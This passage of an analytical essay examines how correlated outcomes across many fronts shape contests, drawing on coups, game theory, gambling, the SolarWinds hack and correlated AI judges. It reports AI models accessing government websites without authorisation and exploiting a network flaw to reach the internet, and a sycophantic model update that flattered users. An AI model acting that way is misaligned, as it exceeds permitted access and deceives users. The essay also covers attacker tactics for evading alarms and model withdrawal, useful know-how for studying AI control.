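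In practice, warnings can take months to arrive. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website in June, but that Australia heard about it only in September, through an email to a public mailbox. OpenAI later said that its models had accessed four government sites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. A warning that late would not have helped the operators of the other sites.

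An attacker can also try to strike every front at once. If every operation finishes before anyone can pass on a warning, each detection loses the attacker at most one front. But a simultaneous attack needs preparation on every front, and defenders can detect that too. If three quarters of each operation's 2% risk of detection falls in the preparation, the attacker reaches the day of the attack with all 100 operations undetected only 22% of the time.

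Even a prompt alarm achieves little if the defenders can't act on it. Suppose that after an alarm each front stops its operation with probability r, independently of the others, and that the attacker needs more than half of 100 operations to succeed. At r = 0.6, about 40 operations survive the alarm, and the attacker's overall chance of success is 15%, hardly better than before. At r = 0.4, about 60 survive, and the overall chance rises to 98%. The steep threshold returns because the fronts are nearly independent again after the alarm.

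That threshold is much less steep if one cause, such as an off-switch that may or may not work, decides whether anybody can respond. The attacker's chance is then 48% at r = 0.6 and 65% at r = 0.4.

### The plot of 20 July 1944

In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler and take over the state. Their plan depended on Valkyrie, a set of secret army orders for putting down unrest. Once Hitler was dead, they would send the orders to military districts across Germany and the occupied territories, and troops there would seize control. Each city was a front, and so was Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, where Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb under a conference table.

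The bomb went off at 12:42 p.m., and Hitler survived with minor injuries. Stauffenberg saw the explosion, assumed Hitler was dead, and flew to Berlin. The conspirators issued the Valkyrie orders at about 4 p.m., more than three hours after losing the front on which the others depended.

For a while the plot advanced anyway. Troops marched on the government quarter in Berlin, the conspirators in Paris put the Gestapo and the SS out of action for several hours, and officers in Vienna, Prague and Kassel carried out some of the orders, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944*. But most district commands received the orders late, along with contrary ones from Hitler's headquarters. By evening the coup was failing in all of these cities. At about seven, Hitler spoke by phone to the major whose troops were surrounding the Propaganda Ministry and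 ordered him to retake Berlin.

According to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the conspirators and their enemies agreed that soldiers would not follow rebel generals while Hitler was alive. Early in the afternoon, many officers believed the assurance that the whole army had joined the coup. After Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even supporters began to desert. If this account is right, recruiting more cities could never have raised the conspirators' chance of success above their chance of killing Hitler.

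The timing suggests that the news of Hitler's survival did much to defeat the coup. He was alive at both five o'clock and nine, but the coup was still gaining ground where officers did not know it. The conspirators never gained access to a radio station, so they could neither block the announcement nor answer it. Orbach thinks that if they had controlled the stations, they might have isolated Hitler long enough to overthrow the regime, though it would have been extremely difficult. Nobody can say what would have happened in the cities if the bomb had killed him.

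### Why officers join the side they expect to win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 for *Seizing Power*, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh argues that coups are *coordination games*, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing, rather than battles won by the stronger force or elections won by the more popular side. Officers in Ghana told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

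A model of riots that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows how strongly one outcome can affect the rest. Applied to 100 army units, it might have one unit that will rebel on its own, another that will join once one has rebelled, a third that will join once two have, and so on up to the last, which waits for 99. All 100 rebel. If the second unit instead waits for two rebels, the first rebels and no other unit follows. The two armies are almost equally willing to rebel, yet one coup wins every unit and the other wins only one. An observer who can't see how many rebels each unit is waiting for should treat the units' choices as highly correlated.

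The attacker can exploit this as easily as the defender can. Singh advises plotters to seize the main broadcasting station and announce that they have already won, a tactic that a review in Australian Outlook describes as bluffing officers into thinking most of the army has defected. During the Soviet coup of 1991, the defenders bluffed better. According to Singh, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the country that the plotters' troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

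Orbach accepts much of this theory but objects that Singh leaves out too much. Singh's sample starts in 1950, and seven of the eight coups the book examines closely were in Ghana. Beliefs about who will win also depend on ideology. When young officers seized central Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided commanders began to think the rebels would succeed. Then the emperor ordered the army to crush them, and nobody who mattered could support them, because the rebels too regarded his authority as divine. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took a major television station and broadcast to the nation, as Singh would have recommended. President Erdoğan answered through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup failed. A single announcement is a much weaker signal when the other side can contradict it within minutes.

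### Withdrawing an AI model everywhere

When a company runs an AI model on its own servers, it can withdraw every copy after finding a fault in one. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

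OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in general use for roughly four days.

The tests before release amounted to a shared monitor, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were positive.

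This fault was visible in ordinary conversations, and the model did nothing to hide it or to prevent its own replacement. The case is good evidence that a developer can remove a model everywhere within days, but weak evidence that the developer would notice a model acting covertly. The Korea Times describes an incident closer to covert action. In September 2026, OpenAI suspended training of its most powerful models because of what one of them did during a test. That model was not supposed to have internet access, but it exploited a flaw in the network settings and got answers from an outside chatbot.

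A government can also raise the alarm. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The company understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration it reviewed, the jailbreak had turned up only a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so even this order did not stop its systems on every front where they were working.

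Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial product, according to Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The dispute points to a weakness of shared alarms. If one warning shuts down everything, a false warning does great damage, so people who could act on a warning may hesitate. A shutdown may also be impossible, because a developer cannot recall a model that users have downloaded to their own computers.

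### When earlier results change nothing

Early results do not always affect later fronts, even when both sides know the score. In *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*, Klumpp and Konrad (2018) studied two sides that fight one front after another until one has won a majority. Each side has a fixed budget, and anything left at the end is worthless. A side has a reason to save for later fronts, because they are more likely to be decisive, and a reason to spend early, because the contest may end before it reaches them. Klumpp and Konrad proved that these two considerations cancel exactly. For a broad class of contest success functions, including Tullock's with r up to 1, each side spends the same amount on every front it reaches.

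The proof compares two neighbouring fronts. Suppose r = 1, the opponent spends 1 on each front, and a side has 4 to divide between them. If it spends 2 and 2, it wins both with probability 0.44 and loses both with probability 0.11. If it spends 3 and 1, these probabilities become 0.375 and 0.125. Uneven spending makes winning both less likely and losing both more likely, whatever the score.

A side with twice its opponent's budget therefore wins each front with probability 2/3. In a contest over three fronts, its chance of winning overall is 74%. If it loses the first front, it must win both of the others, so its overall chance falls to 44%, although its chance on the next front is still 2/3.

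The result changes if the sides can choose their spending on each front after seeing the earlier results. Suppose two equal players compete in a best-of-three contest for a prize worth 1, again with r = 1. If they reach a third front, each spends 1/4 and wins half the time, so reaching it is worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 to each. On the second front, the player who won the first is therefore fighting for 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, while the loser is fighting for only 1/4. The leader spends three times as much and wins 75% of the time. The players differ only in the first result, yet the outcome correlation between the first two fronts is 0.5.

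This discouragement can disappear when teams compete and a different pair of players meets on each front. In Fu, Lu and Pan's model in *Team Contests with Multiple Pairwise Battles*, the second player on the team that lost the first front will not have to fight on the third, because a teammate will. Winning the second front raises that player's chance of the team prize from 0 to 1/2, and it raises the opponent's from 1/2 to 1. Both have the same amount at stake, so each is equally likely to win the front. Fu and colleagues proved that in contests of any length where the odds on each front depend only on the ratio of efforts, the score never affects the odds on a front that can still change the result.

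The score can still affect how hard people try. *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three fronts. When the players on the last front know the earlier results, they have everything at stake half the time and nothing at stake the other half. Average spending and the odds are the same as when they don't know. But if extra spending brings diminishing returns, announcing the score reduces the teams' total output.

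Links between fronts may also leave the odds unchanged. In *Interconnected Conflict*, Dziubiński, Goyal and Zhou (2024) model a contest in which effort on one front spills over to its neighbours, as an advertisement in one region may reach the next. Both sides adjust their spending to the spillovers, and each side's odds on every front are the same as they would be without spillovers.

These theorems show that fronts need not be correlated just because they come one after another or lie close together. But the theorems assume that both sides know from the start that they are in a contest, so they don't cover a covert attack that defenders discover only when an alarm goes off. In Tullock's formula with r = 1, an attacker who outspends an unsuspecting defender four to one wins a front 80% of the time. If a warning leads the defender to outspend the attacker four to one, the attacker's chance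 falls to 20%.

Fu and colleagues' result also fails if players know things about their own teammates that their opponents do not. A player who knows that the remaining teammates are weak may give up after one early loss, while the opponent keeps fighting hard. A rebel officer has the same reason to stop after hearing that the government has retaken the first city, if the officer knows that the neighbouring garrisons were reluctant to join.

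## Which side gains from correlation

Correlation usually helps the side that would probably lose if the fronts were independent. Under majority rule, a side with a 40% chance of winning each front wins 2% of contests with 101 independent fronts. In the normal model with a latent correlation of 0.25, it wins about 31% of contests with many fronts. If a single draw decides every front, it wins 40%. The other side's chance of winning falls by the same amount, because the two sides' chances add up to one.

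The weaker side wins 40% of the fronts on average in all three cases. To win a majority of 101 fronts, it needs about ten percentage points more. If the fronts are independent, the share it wins has a standard deviation of five points, so it has to finish two standard deviations above average. With a latent correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation is 20 points, so it only has to finish half a standard deviation above average.

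In the normal model, no value of ρ raises this side's chance of winning the contest above 40%. A lopsided pattern could, if it were the reverse of the one that left a side with front odds of 0.6 winning only 30% of its contests. But few sides could arrange to win so narrowly and lose so heavily.

### Other winning rules

Let τ (tau) be the share of fronts that a side must win. In the normal model, once the shared luck W has taken a value, the side wins each front with probability

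Θ = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × W) / √(1 − ρ))

With countless fronts, the share it wins settles at Θ, so it wins overall if Θ is above τ. That happens when W is small enough, and solving for W gives

overall odds → Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(τ)) / √ρ)

Under majority rule, τ is one half, so Φ⁻¹(τ) is zero and the formula reduces to the one for a majority. The next table applies the general formula to two sides that must each win 80% of the fronts.

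| Latent correlation ρ | Overall odds at p = 0.6 | Overall odds at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If a side has a 0.6 chance of winning each front and needs only a majority of them, correlation hurts it. If it needs 80% of the fronts, it will almost certainly lose when the outcomes are independent, but correlation gives it a chance. Whether correlation helps a side depends on whether p, its chance of winning each front, is below τ, the share of fronts it needs.

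As correlation rises, the side with front odds of 0.9 sees its odds of winning the contest fall to a low of 83% near ρ = 0.57 and then recover. At moderate correlations, the shared factor often leaves it with 60% or 70% of the fronts, which is less than the required share. As ρ approaches 1, the side wins either nearly all the fronts or nearly none, so the required share no longer matters.

### Winning every front, or only one

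Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, describe contests in which an attacker wins by taking any one front, so the defender must hold them all. Their examples include power grids, oil pipelines and computer networks, where losing one component may disable the whole system.

Suppose a defender holds each of ten targets with probability 0.9. If the outcomes are independent, it holds all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The next table uses the all-or-nothing model, in which a single shock sometimes decides the outcome on every front.

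| Outcome correlation | Defender holds all 10 | Attacker takes at least one of 10 | Defender holds all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 65% | almost 0 |
| 0.25 | 49% | 51% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 45% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Here a defender that is far stronger on every front gains from correlation, even if it is already likely to win, because its losses tend to fall on the same occasions instead of being scattered over many. A defender that holds each of ten targets with probability 0.99 keeps them all 90% of the time if the outcomes are independent and 99% of the time if they are always the same. The attacker needs only one success, so it does better when its attempts fail independently. Cross-targeting, which aimed warheads from different missiles at each silo, worked for the same reason.

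How much correlation helps the defender also depends on the kind of correlation. In the normal model, any ρ below 1 leaves some local luck on each front, so the chance of holding every front still falls toward zero as fronts are added, though more slowly than it would without correlation. In the all-or-nothing model, that chance never falls below the chance of a shared shock that favors the defender.

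Whether a defender should use one design everywhere depends on what counts as defeat. If losing any one substation blacks out the grid, ten different designs give the attacker ten chances to find a bad one. If the grid fails only when most substations do, a single design is more dangerous. If damage is proportional to the number of substations lost, mixing designs of equal quality does not change the average damage.

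### One large bet or many small ones

A side that can choose how closely its fronts are linked is like a gambler choosing the size of a bet. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who needs a fixed sum and places no value on anything less. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* explains their result.

An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, of which 18 are red, so a bet on red wins with probability 18/38. A gambler with 10 units who needs 20 can stake everything on one spin and succeed 47% of the time. The alternative is to bet one unit at a time until reaching 20 or going broke. With x units in hand, a target of a units, and a probability p of winning each bet, the chance of success is

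(((1 − p)/p)^x − 1) / (((1 − p)/p)^a − 1)

For x = 10 and a = 20, this is 26%. Betting two units at a time raises it to 37%. A gambler who tries to turn 100 units into 200 with one-unit bets succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, whereas a single bet of 100 succeeds 47% of the time.

The house keeps about 5% of every stake on average. The gambler who bets once stakes 10 units and loses half a unit on average, while the gambler who bets one unit at a time makes 92 bets on average and loses nearly five units. Both end with either 20 units or nothing, so the one who loses more on average is less likely to reach 20.

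Dubins and Savage proved that when the odds are unfavourable, no strategy beats *bold play*, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. When the odds are favourable and there is a minimum bet, the best strategy is to bet the minimum each time. If the gambler won each spin with probability 20/38, one-unit bets would reach the target 74% of the time and a single large bet 53%.

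Pontiggia (2005), in *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities*, analysed a game in which both players choose how much to risk, unlike in roulette, where the house doesn't. In each round, a player who stakes *a* against the opponent's *b* wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), but a handicap multiplies one player's chance by a number *w* below 1. Pontiggia proved that the only equilibrium is for the handicapped player to stake everything in every round and for the opponent to stake a single unit.

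Suppose w is 0.9 and each player has 10 units. If both staked everything, the handicapped player would win 45% of the time. But if the stronger player splits this gamble into ten by risking one unit per round, the handicapped player must win ten rounds in a row, with the handicap applying each time. The chance of this is 0.9^10 × 0.5, or 17%.

A casino may cap the size of a bet, and an attacker may find no single gamble large enough to settle the contest. Schweinsberg (2004) showed in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* that bold play, or betting as much as possible, is not always best under such a limit. For many caps, the gambler sometimes does better by staking slightly less than the maximum, because a loss would then leave enough money to recover in fewer wins.

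### Risk and rivals

Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, reached a similar conclusion about contests with many entrants. Each entrant does better with a riskier performance if fewer than half of them win a prize, and with a safer one if more than half do. Suppose all performances follow the same normal distribution and the top 10% win. An entrant who doubles the standard deviation of their performance, without changing its average, raises their chance of winning from 10% to 26%. If the top 90% win, the same change lowers that chance from 90% to 74%.

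A companion paper, *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, extends this to contestants in unequal positions. A contestant with a low average, a large handicap or poor results so far should take as much risk as possible, and one in a strong position should take as little as possible, though in some contests an intermediate level is best.

Gaba and colleagues also let entrants choose how closely their performance follows that of their rivals. An entrant should follow its rivals closely when there are many winners, but not when there are few. Similarly, a weaker army wants less correlation with its enemy's performance, even though it wants more correlation between its own fronts. Suppose one side's average performance is one standard deviation below its opponent's. It wins 24% of the time if the two performances are independent, but only about 1%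 of the time if their correlation is 0.9.

### One flaw or many defences

Under majority rule, a weaker attacker should look for a flaw that all the fronts share. Suppose it attacks each of 101 fronts with a separate method, and each method works with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The attacker then takes about 40 fronts on average and wins a majority about 2% of the time. If it instead exploits a single flaw that has a 5% chance of working on every front and otherwise works on none, it takes only about five fronts on average but wins a majority 5% of the time.

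A stronger attacker, unlike a weaker one, does better when the outcomes on different fronts are independent. If its chance of winning each front is 0.6, it wins a majority of them 98% of the time with independent methods, but only 60% of the time with a single method. It should exploit a flaw shared by all the fronts only if that flaw is almost sure to work.

The stronger defender wants variety for the same reason, and its chance of winning depends more on the number of designs than on the number of fronts. Suppose its best design holds a front with probability 0.6, and any flaw in a design affects every front that uses it. If all 101 fronts use that design, the defender wins 60% of the time. Three independent designs of the same quality, each on about a third of the fronts, raise this to about 65%, and 11 raise it to about 75%.

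Variety is of limited use because the other designs are usually worse than the best one. With 11 designs, the defender's overall chance of winning falls below 60% once the average chance of winning a front drops below about 54%. If that average falls to 45%, the defender wins only 37% of the time, so a defender who was favoured with the best design alone is now likely to lose. The designs may also be less independent than they look. For instance, AI models from different companies share many of their errors.

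Each design also needs its own testing, spare parts and trained staff. A budget that would pay for thorough tests of one design may leave 11 half tested, which lowers the odds on each front again. A manager who counts average losses will see no return on this spending, because variety makes defeat on most fronts less likely without increasing the average number that hold.

### When effort links the fronts

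Outcomes on different fronts can also be correlated because of how the sides choose their effort. In Kovenock and Roberson's models, luck is independent across fronts, so any correlation comes from the sides' decisions.

In one of Kovenock and Roberson's examples, the side with more force on a front always wins it, so luck plays no part. Two sides fight over fronts worth 10 each to whoever takes them. Only one side can buy an investment, such as a command centre, that adds 5 units of force to every front at a cost of 2 per front. Any other unit of force costs 1. If either side were predictable, the other could outbid it cheaply or save its money, so both choose at random. In the equilibrium they describe, the side with access to the investment buys it 80% of the time. Both sides spread their force evenly across the fronts, so one of them wins every front, and the contest is a single gamble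 even though the fronts share no hidden flaw. The side that cannot invest wins about 40% of the time.

Something similar happens under majority rule when luck does affect each front. In the Tullock contests that Kuang and Lu studied, each side spreads its effort evenly but may choose the total at random. Suppose r = 1 and the two sides have equal costs. If each side chose a fixed effort, the only possible equilibrium would cost each of them 15/32 of the prize with six fronts and 35/64 with seven. Each side would win half the time, so with seven fronts it would do better to stay out. Spending rises because more fronts make the overall result more sensitive to effort. From seven fronts on, both sides therefore choose their total effort at random.

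Suppose the weaker side's effort costs 25% more than its opponent's. Kuang and Lu's results imply that with seven or more fronts and r = 1, this side stays out of the contest 20% of the time and otherwise draws its effort from the same distribution as its opponent. When it takes part, its chances are even both on each front and overall, so its front odds and overall odds are both 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, whether there are seven fronts or 101. Someone who knew only the front odds and assumed independence would put its chance of winning a majority of 101 fronts at 2%.

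A weaker side also gets 40% when one draw of luck decides everything, but here the fronts are independent again once both sides have chosen their totals. The steepening then reappears, so an observer who learned both totals could often predict the winner. Knowing the totals would not help much if an undiscovered flaw linked the fronts.

Effort can also link contests that need the same skills. He, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Effort Decisions in Contests with Shared Attributes*, studied equally able contestants who enter two contests and can train for each. They call the contests positively correlated if the easiest way to improve in one also helps in the other. If luck plays no part, two such contests are equivalent to one, and contestants try to win both. When training for one contest hurts their chances in the other, contestants have to trade one off against the other. For example, showmanship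 may help a politician in some roles and hurt in others.

Correlated effort does not always produce positively correlated outcomes. Kovenock and Roberson describe an attacker who needs to take only one target. As before, the side with more force at a target always wins it. Suppose there are ten targets, and holding them all is worth 20 to the defender, while taking one is worth 1 to the attacker. In equilibrium, the defender picks a level of force at random and applies it to every target. A second attack would then be wasted, since the stronger of two attacks succeeds whenever the weaker one does. Half the time the attacker does not attack, and otherwise it attacks a single target with a 50% chance of success. The defender's effort is perfectly correlated across targets, but the attacker never takes more than one, so the outcomes have a slightly negative correlation.

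If the sides' efforts instead set the odds through Tullock's formula with r = 1, each target gives the attacker a separate chance of a lucky win, so the attacker hits all ten with equal force. The defender holds each target with probability 20/21 but keeps the whole network only 61% of the time, compared with 75% when force alone decides.

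## What happens when one side can discover the shared factor first

A contest that depends on a hidden flaw is a gamble only for people who don't know whether the flaw exists. Suppose an attacker plans to use one method on 101 fronts and needs to win a majority of them. With probability 1/2, the defender's equipment has a flaw that the method exploits. The attacker wins each front with probability 0.9 if the flaw exists and 0.1 if it doesn't. An attacker who doesn't know whether it exists has a 0.5 chance of winning any given front. The chance of winning a majority is also about 0.5, because the attacker almost always wins one if the flaw exists and almost never does otherwise.

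Suppose the attacker first tries the method on one front. A success is nine times as likely with the flaw as without it, so by Bayes' rule each success multiplies the odds that the flaw exists by nine, and each failure divides them by nine.

| Trials so far | Chance that the flaw exists | Chance of winning the next front | Overall odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
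| One success | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Two successes | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.988 |
| Three successes | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

If the fronts were independent and the attacker knew its chance on each was 0.5, a trial would reveal nothing about the other fronts, and its overall chance would still be 0.5 after three successes. Here the outcome correlation is 0.64, so the result on one front is good evidence about the rest. Once the attacker knows that the flaw exists, only local luck remains, and it averages out over many fronts. The attacker would then win a majority of three fronts 97% of the time, and a majority of 101 practically always.

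### Committing blind or testing first

Some attackers have to commit without a trial, while others can test first with few resources and decide not to attack if the results are bad. A cautious attacker might keep testing until successes outnumber failures by two, and give up if failures lead by two. This takes 2.4 trials on average.

| Attacker | Attacks | Attacks and wins | Attacks and loses | Wins when it attacks |
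|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits blind | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Attacks after one successful trial | 50% | 45% | 5% | 90% |
| Attacks once two successes ahead | 50% | 49% | 1% | 99% |

An observer who knows nothing about the trials would put the chance of a successful attack at about one half for both the blind attacker and the cautious tester, because testing doesn't make the flaw more likely to exist. But if an attack begins, the observer should expect it to succeed half the time if the attacker is blind and 99% of the time if it has tested. A historian who looked only at the tester's attacks would see almost no failures, and might conclude that the tester was far stronger on every front than it was.

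Testing also weakens deterrence. If an attacker loses nine times as much from a defeat as it gains from a victory, attacking is worthwhile only when its overall chance of winning is above 90%. The cautious tester would attack half the time under these conditions, while a blind attacker would never attack.

The contest looked like a coin flip only because the attacker had one method and one chance to use it. An attacker that tests for a flaw and doesn't find it can test for a different one. Suppose there are five possible flaws, each with an independent 1/2 chance of existing, and the attacker tests for them one after another. It then has a 97% chance of finding a flaw it trusts, and it wins about 96% of the time overall.

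The hackers who broke into SolarWinds, an American software company, seem to have run a trial of this kind. According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, the October 2019 release of its Orion program contained changes designed to test whether the hackers could insert code. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* describes the test code as empty classes, or program parts that do nothing. From February 2020 the hackers inserted a real backdoor of almost 4,000 lines, and SolarWinds didn't learn of it until that December. The backdoor carried the company's own digital signature, so one successful trial at SolarWinds gave the hackers information about every customer who would install the program. The trial tested only the first step, because empty classes couldn't show whether a working backdoor would escape notice on the customers' networks.

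### What the defender can learn

A defender that notices a successful trial should raise its estimate that the flaw exists to 0.9, just as the attacker does. If it finds and repairs the flaw, the attacker's chance on every front falls to 0.1. So a trial puts the attacker's chances on all the fronts at risk, much as a shared alarm does.

Suppose the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each trial, and noticing one leads to repairs that end the whole campaign. The cautious tester with one possible flaw then gets through its trials unnoticed 78% of the time, and its chance of attacking and winning falls from 49% to 38%. With five possible flaws to work through, that chance falls from 96% to 62%.

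People can notice something odd without finding the cause. SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases that it thought might be related to the backdoor, though it was still investigating them. It had investigated the first case with the customer and two security companies, but none of them had found the malicious code.

An attacker can also reveal what it has learned by acting on it. *Strategic Inference with a Single Private Sample* (2019) models an attacker who has private information about one of two targets, and a defender who tries to infer that information from the attacker's behaviour. An attacker who is confident that one target is more valuable may still do better to choose the other, because going after the more valuable one raises the attacker's chance of being caught.

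Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, studied when to use a secret method of breaking into a computer system. They define its *stealth* as the chance that it will still work next year if used now, and its *persistence* as the chance that it will still work if left unused. In one of their examples, the stakes each year are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, and using the method halves its chance of lasting. If the method is certain to last while unused, the owner should wait for stakes of at least 4. If it has only a 10% chance of lasting while unused, the owner should use it immediately, whatever the stakes. A trial exposes the method to discovery and gains only information, so it makes most sense when stealth is high.

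The side that finds a flaw can remain the only one that knows about it for a long time. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that others independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the known vulnerabilities in two web browsers over three years. That evidence is more than a decade old, and AI systems that search for flaws may have shortened this period. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography within a few months of each other, and these may have been the same weaknesses.

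The weaknesses already existed, but the discovery changed who could exploit or repair them. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that other laboratories could make the same discoveries. Defenders have an advantage because they can test their own systems without worrying that an attacker will notice, but they have to finish the repairs before an attacker finds the same weaknesses.

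A failed attack that everyone sees can protect the defender even if the defender repairs nothing. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models many people deciding whether to attack a government or a currency, which falls if enough of them attack. Nobody knows exactly how many are needed. If the first attack fails, everyone learns that the target isn't very weak, and nobody attacks again without new information. New private information about the target's strength can make another attack possible.

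Correlation between the defender's own choices can also help an attacker. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two rangers who patrol four areas by choosing at random among three schedules. A poacher who watches one particular area in the morning can always identify an area that will be unguarded in the afternoon. Some correlation is unavoidable when guards are scarce, because a guard in one place can't be in another. But the defender can reduce it by using the most random mixture of schedules that still protects each area as often as before.

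### What a trial cannot reveal

Some trials are possible only after earlier successes. In *CyGym* (2025), a simulation of computer attacks, a probe can reveal which operating system a device runs or whether a port is open. The attacker can send the probe only from a device that it already controls and that is connected to the target.

A trial on an easier target is much less informative. Suppose the test front is poorly defended, so the method works there with probability 0.9 if the flaw exists and 0.6 if it doesn't. One success raises the probability of the flaw only from 0.5 to 0.6. The attacker would need six successes in a row to raise it above 0.9, compared with one in the earlier example.

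Some conditions are impossible to rehearse. Soviet planners, for example, could not test a warhead on an American silo. The owners of a weapon can face the same problem. Eardley (2005), in a report on the reliability of American nuclear weapons, noted that the moratorium on nuclear tests rules out checking the weapons' performance directly by experiment.

Other problems appear only at full scale. A method that works on one network may overload the attacker's servers when it runs on 101, or set off a defence that ignores isolated incidents. If there is a 20% chance of such a problem, and it would ruin the whole attack, no number of successful small trials can raise the attack's chance of success above 80%.

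### Why agreement can be weak evidence

An attacker who can't run a trial might ask several AI models whether the flaw exists. If they all agree, the answer seems almost certain, but a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that K independent advisers who are each right with probability p are right, when unanimous, with probability

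1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K)

They also simulated correlated advisers with the one-factor normal model. The next table shows their results for 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. The last two columns come from calculations with the same model.

| Latent correlation | All 14 are wrong | All 14 are right | Unanimous panels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20 million | 0.7% | 1 in 140,000 |
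| 0.2 | 1 in 2,000 | 6% | 1 in 130 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 66 | 20% | 1 in 14 |

Correlation makes unanimity both more common and less convincing. At a latent correlation of 0.5, a unanimous panel is still right 93% of the time, much more often than one adviser. But anyone who assumed independence would underestimate the risk of error by a factor of about 10,000.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this problem with AI judges that choose the better of two answers. Five small models, each prompted in two ways, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

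If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they are wrong in about 5% of the cases where they agree, compared with less than 1% if their errors were independent. A second judge's agreement therefore reduces the risk of error from 8% to about 5%, which is helpful but much weaker confirmation than it appears. Accuracy still matters a lot. The three strong models reached the right majority verdict 93% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of 11 strong and weak models whose errors were much less correlated.

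More agreement can even lower confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers witnesses at a police line-up. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13%. But 1% of line-ups are badly flawed, for example because the suspect stands out, and in those every witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. Before anyone testifies, the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty.

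| Witnesses, all choosing the suspect | Chance of guilt if every line-up is fair | If 1% are biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 59% |

Ten witnesses would rarely all pick the same suspect in a fair line-up, even if the suspect were guilty, so their agreement suggests that the line-up was biased. Gunn and colleagues connect this to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all the judges voted to convict. But if each witness picked out guilty suspects in fair line-ups more than 90% of the time, unanimity would no longer be suspicious, and each additional witness would eventually strengthen the case.

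The attacker's trials can mislead it in the same way. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the attacker is testing a decoy, which the defender has built to let every attack succeed. Three successes then raise the probability of the flaw to 98.5%, but after 20 in a row that probability has fallen to 93%.

People find this kind of reasoning hard. In an experiment reported in *Too Good to Be True* (Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, 2026), too many signals pointing the same way could be misleading. Participants generally did poorly, and groups did little better than individuals.

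### Chance and ignorance

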